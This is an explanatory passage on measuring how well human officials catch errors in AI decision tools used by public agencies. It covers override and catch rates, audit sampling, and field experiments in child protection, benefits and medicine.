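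The second formula understates the error rate when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose the AI recommends an award of £60 a week, an official raises it to £80, and the claimant should have received £110. The official has overridden a wrong recommendation, but the decision is still wrong.

### When the model improves

Suppose Office A's supplier installs a better model, and *e* falls from 10 to 2 per cent. The officials are as careful as before, with the same catch rate and false override rate. Their override rate drops from 5 per cent to about 1.4 per cent, and the final error rate drops from 6 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

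A reporter who compared the two years might conclude that the officials had stopped checking, and the published figure would be consistent with that. If the old model had stayed in place and the catch rate had fallen from 45 to about 9 per cent, the override rate would also have dropped to 1.4 per cent, but 9.6 per cent of final decisions would have been wrong.

A model can improve while the officials checking it become less alert. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people check a reliable automated system less as its failures become rarer. If Office A's catch rate fell to 20 per cent after the upgrade, it would override 0.9 per cent of recommendations and get 2.1 per cent of decisions wrong. Claimants would still be much better off than under the old model, but not as well off as if the officials had stayed alert.

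Some reluctance to override a better model is sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a standard formula for how strong the evidence of an error should be before a checker changes the original. The required strength rises in proportion to the odds that the original is correct, which are 9 to 1 when *e* is 10 per cent and 49 to 1 when it is 2 per cent. If each kind of mistake is as harmful as before, officials should therefore want evidence more than five times as strong before they override the new model.

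### Research on appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice have faced the same problem of interpretation. They want people to follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, which they call *appropriate reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which is one minus the override rate, but agreement alone doesn't show whether people were right to agree. More of the experiments measured *over-reliance*, or accepting wrong advice, which corresponds to 1 − *c*. Some also measured *under-reliance*, or rejecting correct advice, which corresponds to *f*.

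Signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise, offers one way to separate skill from willingness to override. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. *Sensitivity* is a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and the *criterion* is how much evidence she needs before she acts. Sensitivity is *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is about 2.4 for Office A and exactly zero for Office B. Both offices have a high criterion, so officials in both are slow to override, but only Office A's officials can tell which recommendations are wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) draws a similar distinction and finds that a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the human and can hurt when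 it is less accurate.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides people's losses into two kinds, a division that also suggests a remedy. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. A simplified version of the calculation works for the two offices. A perfect checker limited to 500 overrides would use them all on wrong recommendations and leave 500 errors, or 5 per cent. Both offices have these five points of reliance loss because they override too seldom. Overriding some correct recommendations adds one point of discrimination loss in Office A and nine in Office B.

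Office A might therefore benefit from more time and more encouragement to override. In Office B, the same encouragement would add errors unless officials also got better at choosing which decisions to override. Guo and colleagues compare decisions with the best anyone could make using the information available. This is a fairer standard than perfection, since some errors may be impossible to detect from the file.

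Even a known catch rate doesn't show whether the AI made officials' decisions worse. Suppose Teague had read the consultant's letter first and decided to award the benefit, then changed his mind after seeing the AI's refusal. The AI would have caused the mistake. If he would have refused anyway, the AI would have made no difference. The agency would record a missed error in both cases.

To tell these cases apart, researchers ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. They can then measure how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong, and how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice. For decisions about amounts, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure called weight of advice, which is how far a person's answer moves towards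 the AI's. An agency could collect first decisions for a sample of claims, but this would add work to each one. Officials who must decide before seeing the advice may also check more carefully than they normally do.

### Deciding what counts as an override

The formulas assume that the AI recommends something. Of the three tools that handled Denise's claim, only the drafting tool clearly did. Her risk score prompted a check. If an official carries out the check and clears the claim, the agency could call that an override, because he rejected the suspicion, or an agreement, because the score was meant only to prompt a check. Suppose one flagged claim in five contains an error, and officials judge every one correctly. The override rate is then 80 per cent under the first definition and zero under the second.

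A summary doesn't recommend anything either. If Teague had corrected the wrong walking distance before the drafting tool ran, the tool would probably have produced an award letter. He would have signed it, and the agency would have logged an agreement, even though he had prevented a serious mistake.

Officials also edit drafts. If the agency counts every edit as an override, the rate doesn't distinguish changes of outcome from corrected punctuation. Counting only changes of outcome leaves out cases where an official deletes a false statement about the claimant from a refusal that is otherwise right. Reporting changes of outcome and corrections of fact separately would be better.

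Override rates are even harder to interpret for ranking tools, because an official may never reach the cases at the bottom of the list. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool suggests which cases staff should look at next and what action to consider. According to the Home Office's account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), staff accept a suggestion if they think the action is appropriate and reject it if they don't. But after accepting a suggestion, staff still have to enter the action in a separate casework system for it to happen. An acceptance rate for IPIC would include suggestions that nobody acted on, and a rejection rate would leave out everyone the tool had ranked too low for an official to see.

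The override rate also depends on how long the agency tracks each case. In a hospital study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers noticed that many doctors cancelled a prescription after a warning and then reordered it. The researchers had counted these cases as compliance in earlier work, but now counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. A benefits office would face the same choice if an official accepted the AI's refusal of a claim on Monday and reinstated the claim on Wednesday.

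### Routing, paperwork and averages

An agency can also change its override rate by changing which cases it gives to the AI. Suppose the model is wrong about 2 per cent of simple claims and 20 per cent of complicated ones, and officials have the same catch rate and false override rate as Office A on both kinds. If nine in ten claims are simple, the override rate is 2.2 per cent. If the agency then extends the tool until half are complicated, the rate rises to 5.4 per cent, with no change in the model or the staff.

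Paperwork can lower the override rate. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests. It reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Requiring a supervisor's approval would probably discourage overrides even more. Some of the discouraged overrides would have been mistakes, so a lower rate might mean fewer mistaken overrides, fewer of the tool's errors caught, or both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which removes the imbalance but adds work to every case.

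A single agency-wide rate can hide differences between staff and between cases. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that doctors in a hospital emergency department overrode 64 per cent of warnings on average, but 57 per cent for the most severely ill patients and 69 per cent for the least ill.

Publishing the override rate for each group helps, but it can miss the worst problems. Suppose 8,000 of Office A's 10,000 claims come with medical letters in English and 2,000 with translated letters.

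| | English letters | Translated letters |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 400 | 600 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 360 | 90 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 40 | 10 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong final decisions | 80 (1%) | 520 (26%) |

Both groups have an override rate of 5 per cent, but people with translated letters are 26 times as likely to get a wrong decision. An analyst could find the problem only by comparing error rates or catch rates.

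### The AI-assisted share

The AI-assisted share depends on which tools an office counts. Suppose an office decides 50,000 claims a year. A fraud model scores all of them, officials open an AI summary for 20,000, and a drafting tool writes the letter in 12,000 of those. The office could truthfully report a share of 100, 40 or 24 per cent.

It would also have to define "use". Software can easily record that a summary appeared on the screen, but not whether the official read it. Officials' own use of a general chatbot may leave no record. People can also disagree about whether a tool is AI. Privacy International calls IPIC an AI tool, whereas the Home Office told the ICO that IPIC is "not trained" and applies business rules. Either all or none of the cases that IPIC prioritised were assisted by AI, depending on which description is used.

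The denominator is just as easy to change. If the same office added 150,000 routine annual payment increases to its decision count, the share with an AI summary would fall from 40 to 10 per cent. The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* warns organisations that if they misidentify which step is the decision, they can more easily misjudge whether a human was meaningfully involved in it. Readers of the annual figures would have the same difficulty unless the agency listed the decisions it was counting.

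A share also gives equal weight to very different uses, so a claim that an official barely glanced at would count as much as one he read closely. The share needs to be reported with the number of decisions that AI assisted. Office B's final error rate of 14 per cent means 1,400 wrong decisions if AI assisted 10,000, but 7,000 if it assisted 50,000.

### What a target would do

The two formulas make it possible to estimate the harm a minimum override rate could do. Suppose a minister sees that Office A's override rate has dropped to 1.4 per cent since the better model arrived, and demands a return to 5 per cent. Officials must then override 356 more of every 10,000 recommendations. They have already overridden everything that looked wrong to them, and only 110 of the remaining recommendations are wrong. If they pick the extra files at random, they will correct about four errors and create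 about 352. Meeting the target this way raises the final error rate from 1.6 to 5.1 per cent.

The law can create a similar pressure without a minister's involvement. In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The sound response is to keep evidence of real assessment, but a manager could more easily encourage staff to disagree now and then to make the record look better.

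A ceiling on overrides would do different damage, because officials who had reached it would have to accept recommendations they knew to be wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes an informal ceiling in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support, and advisers could override it. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

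Targets for the AI-assisted share would be easier to meet dishonestly. To meet a minimum, officials could open the AI's summary after deciding, or managers could send the AI complicated claims that it handles badly. To stay below a maximum, officials might switch to unlogged chatbots, and the agency might relabel its ranking tool as office administration. The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting IPIC's suggestions, which is the right policy for a rate that can be too high or too low.

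### Finding the missing rates

The most direct way to learn *e*, *c* and *f* is *blind re-decision*. An agency draws a random sample of finished cases, and a second official decides each one from the original documents, without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. Denise's internal review was not blind, because the reviewer worked from the AI's summary.

A sample used to measure the catch rate must include cases where the official agreed with the AI, because any errors the official missed are among the recommendations they accepted. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered 300 overrides. The reviewers didn't know how often each doctor overrode alerts, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. These were good precautions, and the study could show what proportion of the overrides were justified, but it couldn't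 produce a catch rate because it sampled only overrides.

Second officials make mistakes too, and this becomes a serious problem when the AI is accurate. Suppose the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the second official 5 per cent of the time, independently. They disagree in about 6.8 per cent of cases, and the second official is wrong in nearly three quarters of those. The agency therefore needs somebody senior to settle each disagreement before counting it as an AI error.

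The other difficulty is the size of the sample. If *e* is 10 per cent, 400 blind re-decisions will yield only about 40 AI errors, and the catch rate has to come from those 40. The approximate margin of error, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of AI errors in the sample. For a true catch rate of 45 per cent, that gives:

| Re-decisions | AI error rate | AI errors found | Margin on the catch rate |
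|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | about 40 | 15 points |
| 400 | 2% | about 8 | 34 points |
| 3,800 | 10% | about 380 | 5 points |
| 19,000 | 2% | about 380 | 5 points |

With 400 cases and the old model, Office A could report only that its officials catch between 30 and 60 per cent of errors. With the better model, it would learn almost nothing about that share. If the old model's 40 errors were divided equally among four groups of claimants, each group would have ten, and the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points.

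The same 400 cases give a much better estimate of the final error rate, because every case contributes to it. Office A's 6 per cent would have a margin of about 2.3 points and Office B's 14 per cent a margin of 3.4, so the sample would clearly separate the two. An agency that can review only a modest sample should probably publish the final error rate first, since it is also the figure that matters most to claimants. It can estimate the catch rate more precisely by sampling overrides and agreements separately. The agency already knows how many there are of each, so sampling 100 overrides and 300 agreements would reduce Office A's margin on the catch rate from 15 points to about 11.

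Planting errors in test cases takes less work than finding real ones. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then shows screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits agency could add invented claims with a wrong figure in the summary, as long as it removed them before anyone paid them. With 400 planted errors, the agency could estimate the share that reviewers catch with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, however rare real errors were. The ICO suggests a similar method, "mystery shopping", in *Human review*.

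The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the agency will measure how well its staff spot obvious fakes. It also has to plant correct recommendations, because an official who rejected everything would catch every error. Scores for individual officials will be unreliable if each sees only a few tests. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a common correction, which adds half a catch to the number of errors caught and one to the number planted. Someone who caught all three planted errors would then score 88 per cent instead of 100, and someone who caught none would score 13 instead of zero. Tests may also make staff more vigilant, which is good for claimants but means the measured catch rate may be higher than the true rate before the tests began.

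An agency can publish some figures alongside the override rate without knowing which decisions were correct. It can report how many overrides turned a refusal into an award and how many did the opposite, since wrongful refusals and wrongful awards harm different people. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why direction matters. In its experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those who received AI recommendations were about as accurate overall as those who didn't, but they needed less evidence to answer yes. A similar shift in a fraud team would mean more false accusations and fewer missed frauds, with no change in overall accuracy. The participants were lay people doing word puzzles, so the size of the effect in a benefits office could be quite different.

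Time per case can show that an official did not properly check a file, such as when a forty-page file is approved in 90 seconds. A longer time is weaker evidence that the check was adequate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the results but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about as confident when they missed defects as when they found them. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends considering review times alongside the reasons officials give for rejecting an output.

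*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares tests of this kind with checklists. An auditor can quickly confirm that officials have been trained and have a stop button, but not that they catch errors. Testing whether they do takes money and expertise, and it isn't clear how often an agency should repeat the test after it updates the system or changes its staff. If a supplier replaces the model every few months, the catch rate in an annual report may describe how officials handled a model they no longer use.

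## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Planting errors in an AI's output is the simplest way to measure how many errors reviewers catch, but the most realistic trials with officials have not done this. Those trials show whether AI support helps officials do their work, not how many of the AI's mistakes they catch.

### Risk scores in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with child-protection workers in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. They had only minutes for each report and investigated about 30 per cent. For some families, chosen at random, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years.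 A model calculated the score from the family's past contact with child protection and other services, without using the new report.

The trial covered 4,681 children, and according to their notes, the teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where they could. Children in the score group later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury than the control group, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. That estimate is uncertain (*p* = 0.068), and the published standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the six components in advance, but not the index. For 11 per cent of the children in the score group, workers tried to see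 the score but found it temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about as well as the control group, which supports the view that the score had a real effect.

The teams seem to have chosen better among the reports, without investigating more families or more children with high scores. With the score available, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it. The teams also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted it. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases.

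This trial is good evidence that a score can support officials who have their own information, but it did not test whether they catch errors. The score predicted foster care and did not recommend a decision. A child from a family with a long history might score 19 when the caller describes nothing that the law counts as abuse. The team would be right to take no action, and the score might still be accurate, so a team's departure from the score cannot be counted as either a caught error or a mistake. The trial also had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams outperformed an algorithm-only rule, but the algorithm-only decisions in this comparison were modelled and never actually made.

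In a second trial, officials acted on high scores more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomised access to a risk score across 4,752 referrals in Northampton County (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Supervisors who saw the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. Grimon and Mills regard repeat referrals as a noisy measure of children's welfare, because referrals depend on who reports a family. The hospital records in Colorado are therefore the better measure.

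Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions give some idea of how they respond to risk scores. *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When their decision differed from the score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past. That objection is fair, because the tool doesn't take the new allegation into account, but caseworkers could make it just as easily when the score was right.

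### Advice that confirms a hunch

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested in the Netherlands whether people accept bad advice more readily from a machine than from a person. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, which suggests that automation bias alone does not explain why people accept bad advice from machines.

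In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a human or a machine. The researchers call this *selective adherence*. They did not find it in a third experiment, conducted with civil servants soon after a Dutch scandal over discriminatory childcare-benefit investigations. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

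These results provide only limited reassurance about oversight because the experiments compared trust in machines with trust in experts. People who accept wrong advice equally often from both will still miss errors.

*'Just like I thought'* found a similar pattern among Dutch police officers using a mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgment, and adding an explanation did not affect their trust. Paul Teague had seen Denise Harlow's high risk score before he opened her claim, so he might already have expected to refuse it. A draft refusal would then have confirmed his expectation and given him little reason to open the consultant's letter.

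Officials who disagree with an algorithm are often wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges' bail decisions using quasi-experimental methods, which look for comparisons in existing records that resemble a random trial. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, and that most were no better than chance at choosing when to override it.

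The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops a discriminatory AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay. One group of professionals worked without AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

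The researchers told the third group that relying on its AI could lead to discrimination, but the group still followed it as often as the second group followed the fair AI. Neither group followed its AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Even this limited reliance changed the outcome. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI turned it into a bias against women and also led to discrimination against Italians.

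The result is harder to interpret because the researchers paid professionals according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Professionals who accepted the generic AI's advice were therefore following the incentive, even if the outcome was discriminatory. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. Public agencies can create the same conflict by judging officials on speed or accuracy while expecting them to notice unfairness.

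Bias can also come from human judgment. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and the gap largely disappeared when teams had the score. Only about 170 Black children took part, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

### Reviewing a language model's answers

Older experiments mostly used scores or simple recommendations, and so did much of the research behind Green's conclusion that people oversee algorithms poorly. Text from a language model is harder to check because it can be partly correct, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out. Denise's summary could correctly describe her injury, treatment and old job but get one number wrong.

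In the experiment closest to a benefits office, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about who qualifies and what they must report. Auditors who check food-stamp decisions had verified the answers. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote correct and deliberately incorrect suggestions in advance to set each chatbot's accuracy between 53 and 100 per cent.

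| Accuracy of the chatbot | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the poor chatbots helped caseworkers on average, because the questions were hard. But wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy, cutting it by two thirds on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest. Those are the questions where one would most expect a knowledgeable reviewer to catch an error, yet many caseworkers evidently gave up an answer they would have got right by themselves.

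Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, those given a chatbot that was always correct were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for those without a chatbot. Their false override rate was therefore 35 per cent. When a chatbot was more than about 80 per cent accurate, caseworkers would on average have scored higher by accepting all its suggestions. A real chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers got 85 per cent of the study's questions right.

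The comparison is somewhat unfair to the caseworkers, because the researchers asked them not to look anything up. They could check a suggestion only against memory, while Teague could open the original letters in two clicks.

In another experiment, doctors could check the AI's sources, but the sources sometimes misled them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw a language model's answer with the documents it cited, judged whether each document supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

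In 48 decisions, the physician began with the right answer and the model's answer was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 65 per cent of these decisions, with a wide confidence interval of 51 to 78 per cent. They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where none of the citations seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to.

The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously. The model was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most reviewers thought a citation supported it, and on 66 per cent of the rest. Citations that seemed to support correct advice also made physicians much more willing to accept it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician already inclined to accept the advice may have been readier to see the citation as supporting it, so the difference between 23 of 25 and 8 of 23 may overstate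 the citations' effect. Still, a benefits agency shouldn't assume that its summaries will be safe if they link to the medical letters. An official who sees a link beside "200 metres" may take it as proof that the figure has been checked.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with government adjudicators at Colorado's labour department. The researchers built an AI system that drafts follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefit and their former employers. Using real past cases, they compared questions written by the model alone, by adjudicators who could edit its drafts, and by adjudicators without help. The department's quality-assurance staff assessed the questions.

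In the trial, adjudicators who worked without AI did just as well and just as quickly as those who used the system. Yet the adjudicators rated the system highly, and its questions were much better than those in the department's historical records. An agency that knew only those two facts would probably have bought it. The system may have made different adjudicators' work more consistent. The trial included no planted errors, so it did not measure how often reviewers catch them. It does show that staff can like an AI tool, and produce better work than in the past, even when the tool has improved neither quality nor speed.

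### What might raise the catch rate

Making people decide before they see the AI's output is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system to make its users think. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the British public sector, draws on 35 systematic reviews of AI in government. It reports that cognitive forcing may reduce over-reliance, but that users tend to like a system less the more attention it demands. Agencies that choose tools based on staff preferences may therefore reject the safer design.

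Deciding before seeing the model's answer is not enough by itself. All the physicians in the dermatology study did this, and they still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the model's answer was wrong. Because nobody in the study saw the model's answer first, the study can't show how much worse they would have done that way. In a benefits office, deciding first would also mean reading all forty pages, which would take up most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

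Showing officials how uncertain the AI is seems more practical. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which this helped people identify unreliable advice, made them think more deliberately and reduced over-reliance. The benefit depends on the AI reporting uncertainty where it is likely to be wrong. A summariser that misread 20 as 200 might still report high confidence in the page as a whole, and officials would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every page. Marking each figure that the software could not match to the original letter would show Teague which ones to check.

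The evidence on warnings is mixed. Zerilli and colleagues describe simulated trials in which telling judges that a risk tool was fairly inaccurate seemed to counteract some automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's warning about discrimination did not make professionals follow the generic AI any less than the fair one. A judge who hears that a tool is often wrong can give it less weight, but the professionals would have had to work out which recommendations were discriminatory and accept lower pay for rejecting good predictions.

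Accountability also appears to help. Zerilli and colleagues find that people use algorithms more selectively when they have to answer for their decisions. This gives some support to the proposal that officials should justify agreeing with the AI as well as disagreeing. But being answerable for a decision involves more than writing a justification, since officials could paste in the same sentence every time or ask a language model to write it.

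Training has a poorer record. Zerilli and colleagues report that automation bias affects experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. Feedback may be a better use of the money. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment didn't test that recommendation, but an agency that already plants errors in test cases could test it cheaply by showing half its officials their results and comparing their later performance with that of the other half.

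It is also unclear whether extra time helps. In the Colorado child-protection trial, the score helped most with reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. But the teams chose how long to discuss each report and presumably spent longest on the hardest ones, so the extra time itself may have made no difference.

Zerilli and colleagues recommend effectively barring people from interfering with a machine's output where it clearly outperforms them at part of a task, which would remove the official's check. The food-stamp experiment seems to support this, since caseworkers with the best chatbots scored at least 20 percentage points lower than they would have by accepting every suggestion. But those caseworkers had no documents to consult, and the rule would have stopped Teague from correcting the walking distance even if he had noticed the error. If the machine's part settled the outcome,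 barring officials from changing it could also make the decision legally count as solely automated.

### Conditions the experiments leave out

Each of the experiments on language-model answers relied on an answer key, which real decisions often lack. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that people disagree about the correct outcome of many oversight tasks, especially those involving fairness, and that the accepted view can change. It concludes that for now only expert testimony could prove that automation bias had affected a particular decision. Denise's walking distance is easier to check because the letter gives the figure. Whether she can walk that far "reliably" is a matter of judgment, so it would be hard to measure how well officials handle that question with a planted-error test.

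Participants also had much less to do than Teague. The physicians answered 16 questions and the professionals judged 12 pairs of applicants, and neither group had a queue of claims waiting. The caseworkers' 45 questions come closer to a day's work. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers' attention is divided in their real jobs too. The Colorado adjudicators, by contrast, may have been unusually careful. Even those without AI wrote better questions than the ones in the historical records, perhaps because they knew that somebody would grade them. If people are more careful in experiments, they will catch a larger share of errors there than in an ordinary office.

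All these experiments tested the first person to use the AI's output, and none tested review on request by a second official. An experiment on such reviews could give three groups of officials the same wrongful refusal. One group would get only the AI summary, as Denise's reviewer did, another would get the full file, and the third would get the full file with a note from the claimant saying "I can walk 20 metres, not 200". The experiment would also need some correct refusals and some mistaken complaints, to show whether reviewers can tell a good complaint from a bad one.

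## Override records from systems in use

Override figures from government agencies are scarce, and most of the useful ones come from one Pennsylvania county that let researchers study its files.

### Allegheny County's mandatory flag

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the child-protection hotline, a call worker records the allegation, looks up the family's history and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation for some serious allegations, such as sexual abuse. For the others, which mostly concern neglect, the tool also gives staff a score from 1 to 20.

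In the first version, one model estimated how likely a child was to be reported again within two years, and another estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. If the foster-care model scored a child at 18 or above, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Investigation was then the default, but a supervisor could drop the referral by documenting the reasons.

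*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that between August 2016 and December 2017 the county investigated 66 per cent of the cases that showed the flag, and staff overrode it in the other 34 per cent. The tool's score, like the one in the Colorado trial, left out the new allegation, so the override rate does not measure how often the tool was wrong.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues observed one such decision for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). A judge had asked the county to look into the family of a boy who was already in custody. The family had a long history with public services, and the score was 20. The caseworker wanted to drop the referral, reasoning that a home visit would achieve nothing while the boy was in custody.

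### Wrong scores on the screen

For more than a year, the tool sometimes showed the wrong score because some database queries returned zero for families that did have a record, leaving the model with incomplete data. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The county disclosed the fault and gave researchers both the scores staff had seen and the scores they should have seen. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors as an experiment on real reports of child abuse.

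De-Arteaga and colleagues compared families with similar displayed scores. Among those with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. If staff had followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. Investigators then accepted for services more than half of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced that judgment directly.

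The records suggest that staff used the tool and still noticed many of the families it underrated, rather than avoiding its errors by ignoring it altogether. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 58 per cent of the families who would have qualified for the flag. Afterwards they investigated 71 per cent, and the jump came in the month of the launch.

Staff were worse at spotting false alarms. When the fault produced a false flag, they still investigated 57 per cent of the cases. If those flags are counted as wrong recommendations, staff caught 43 per cent of them, only nine points above the override rate for all flags. That gives a sensitivity score of roughly 0.2, on a scale where guessing scores zero and the careful Office A scored 2.4. The measure is a little harsh, since a family whose true score was 17 might well have needed a visit.

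A later paper by the same researchers, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), adjusted for the type of allegation, the month and the individual call worker. Staff still caught the underestimates, but a mistaken flag seemed to push them towards investigating, and the families they investigated because of one seemed less likely to need services. Only 41 cases had a mistaken flag, and neither of these two effects met the paper's standard for statistical significance. With a group that small, the margin of error on a rate near 57 per cent is about 15 points, so the earlier paper's nine-point difference is also weak evidence that staff recognised false alarms.

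It makes sense that staff would find a false alarm harder to dismiss. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged case, and someone would be held responsible if the child was harmed. They needed no special approval to investigate, although an unnecessary visit burdened the family.

Staff were also unusually well placed to notice a score that was too low. They had the caller's account and the correct records, and many had screened calls for years without a tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who joined later would do as well. Paul Teague could also open the original documents, but his summariser was meant to save him from reading them. The Allegheny result therefore supports having officials work directly with the evidence, but gives less reason to expect them to catch errors in a document meant to replace it.

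### The racial gap in investigations

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened to referrals from August 2016 to May 2018 if the county had let the tool decide, investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff, who could see the score, investigated 62 per cent of Black children and 53 per cent of white children, a gap of 9 points.

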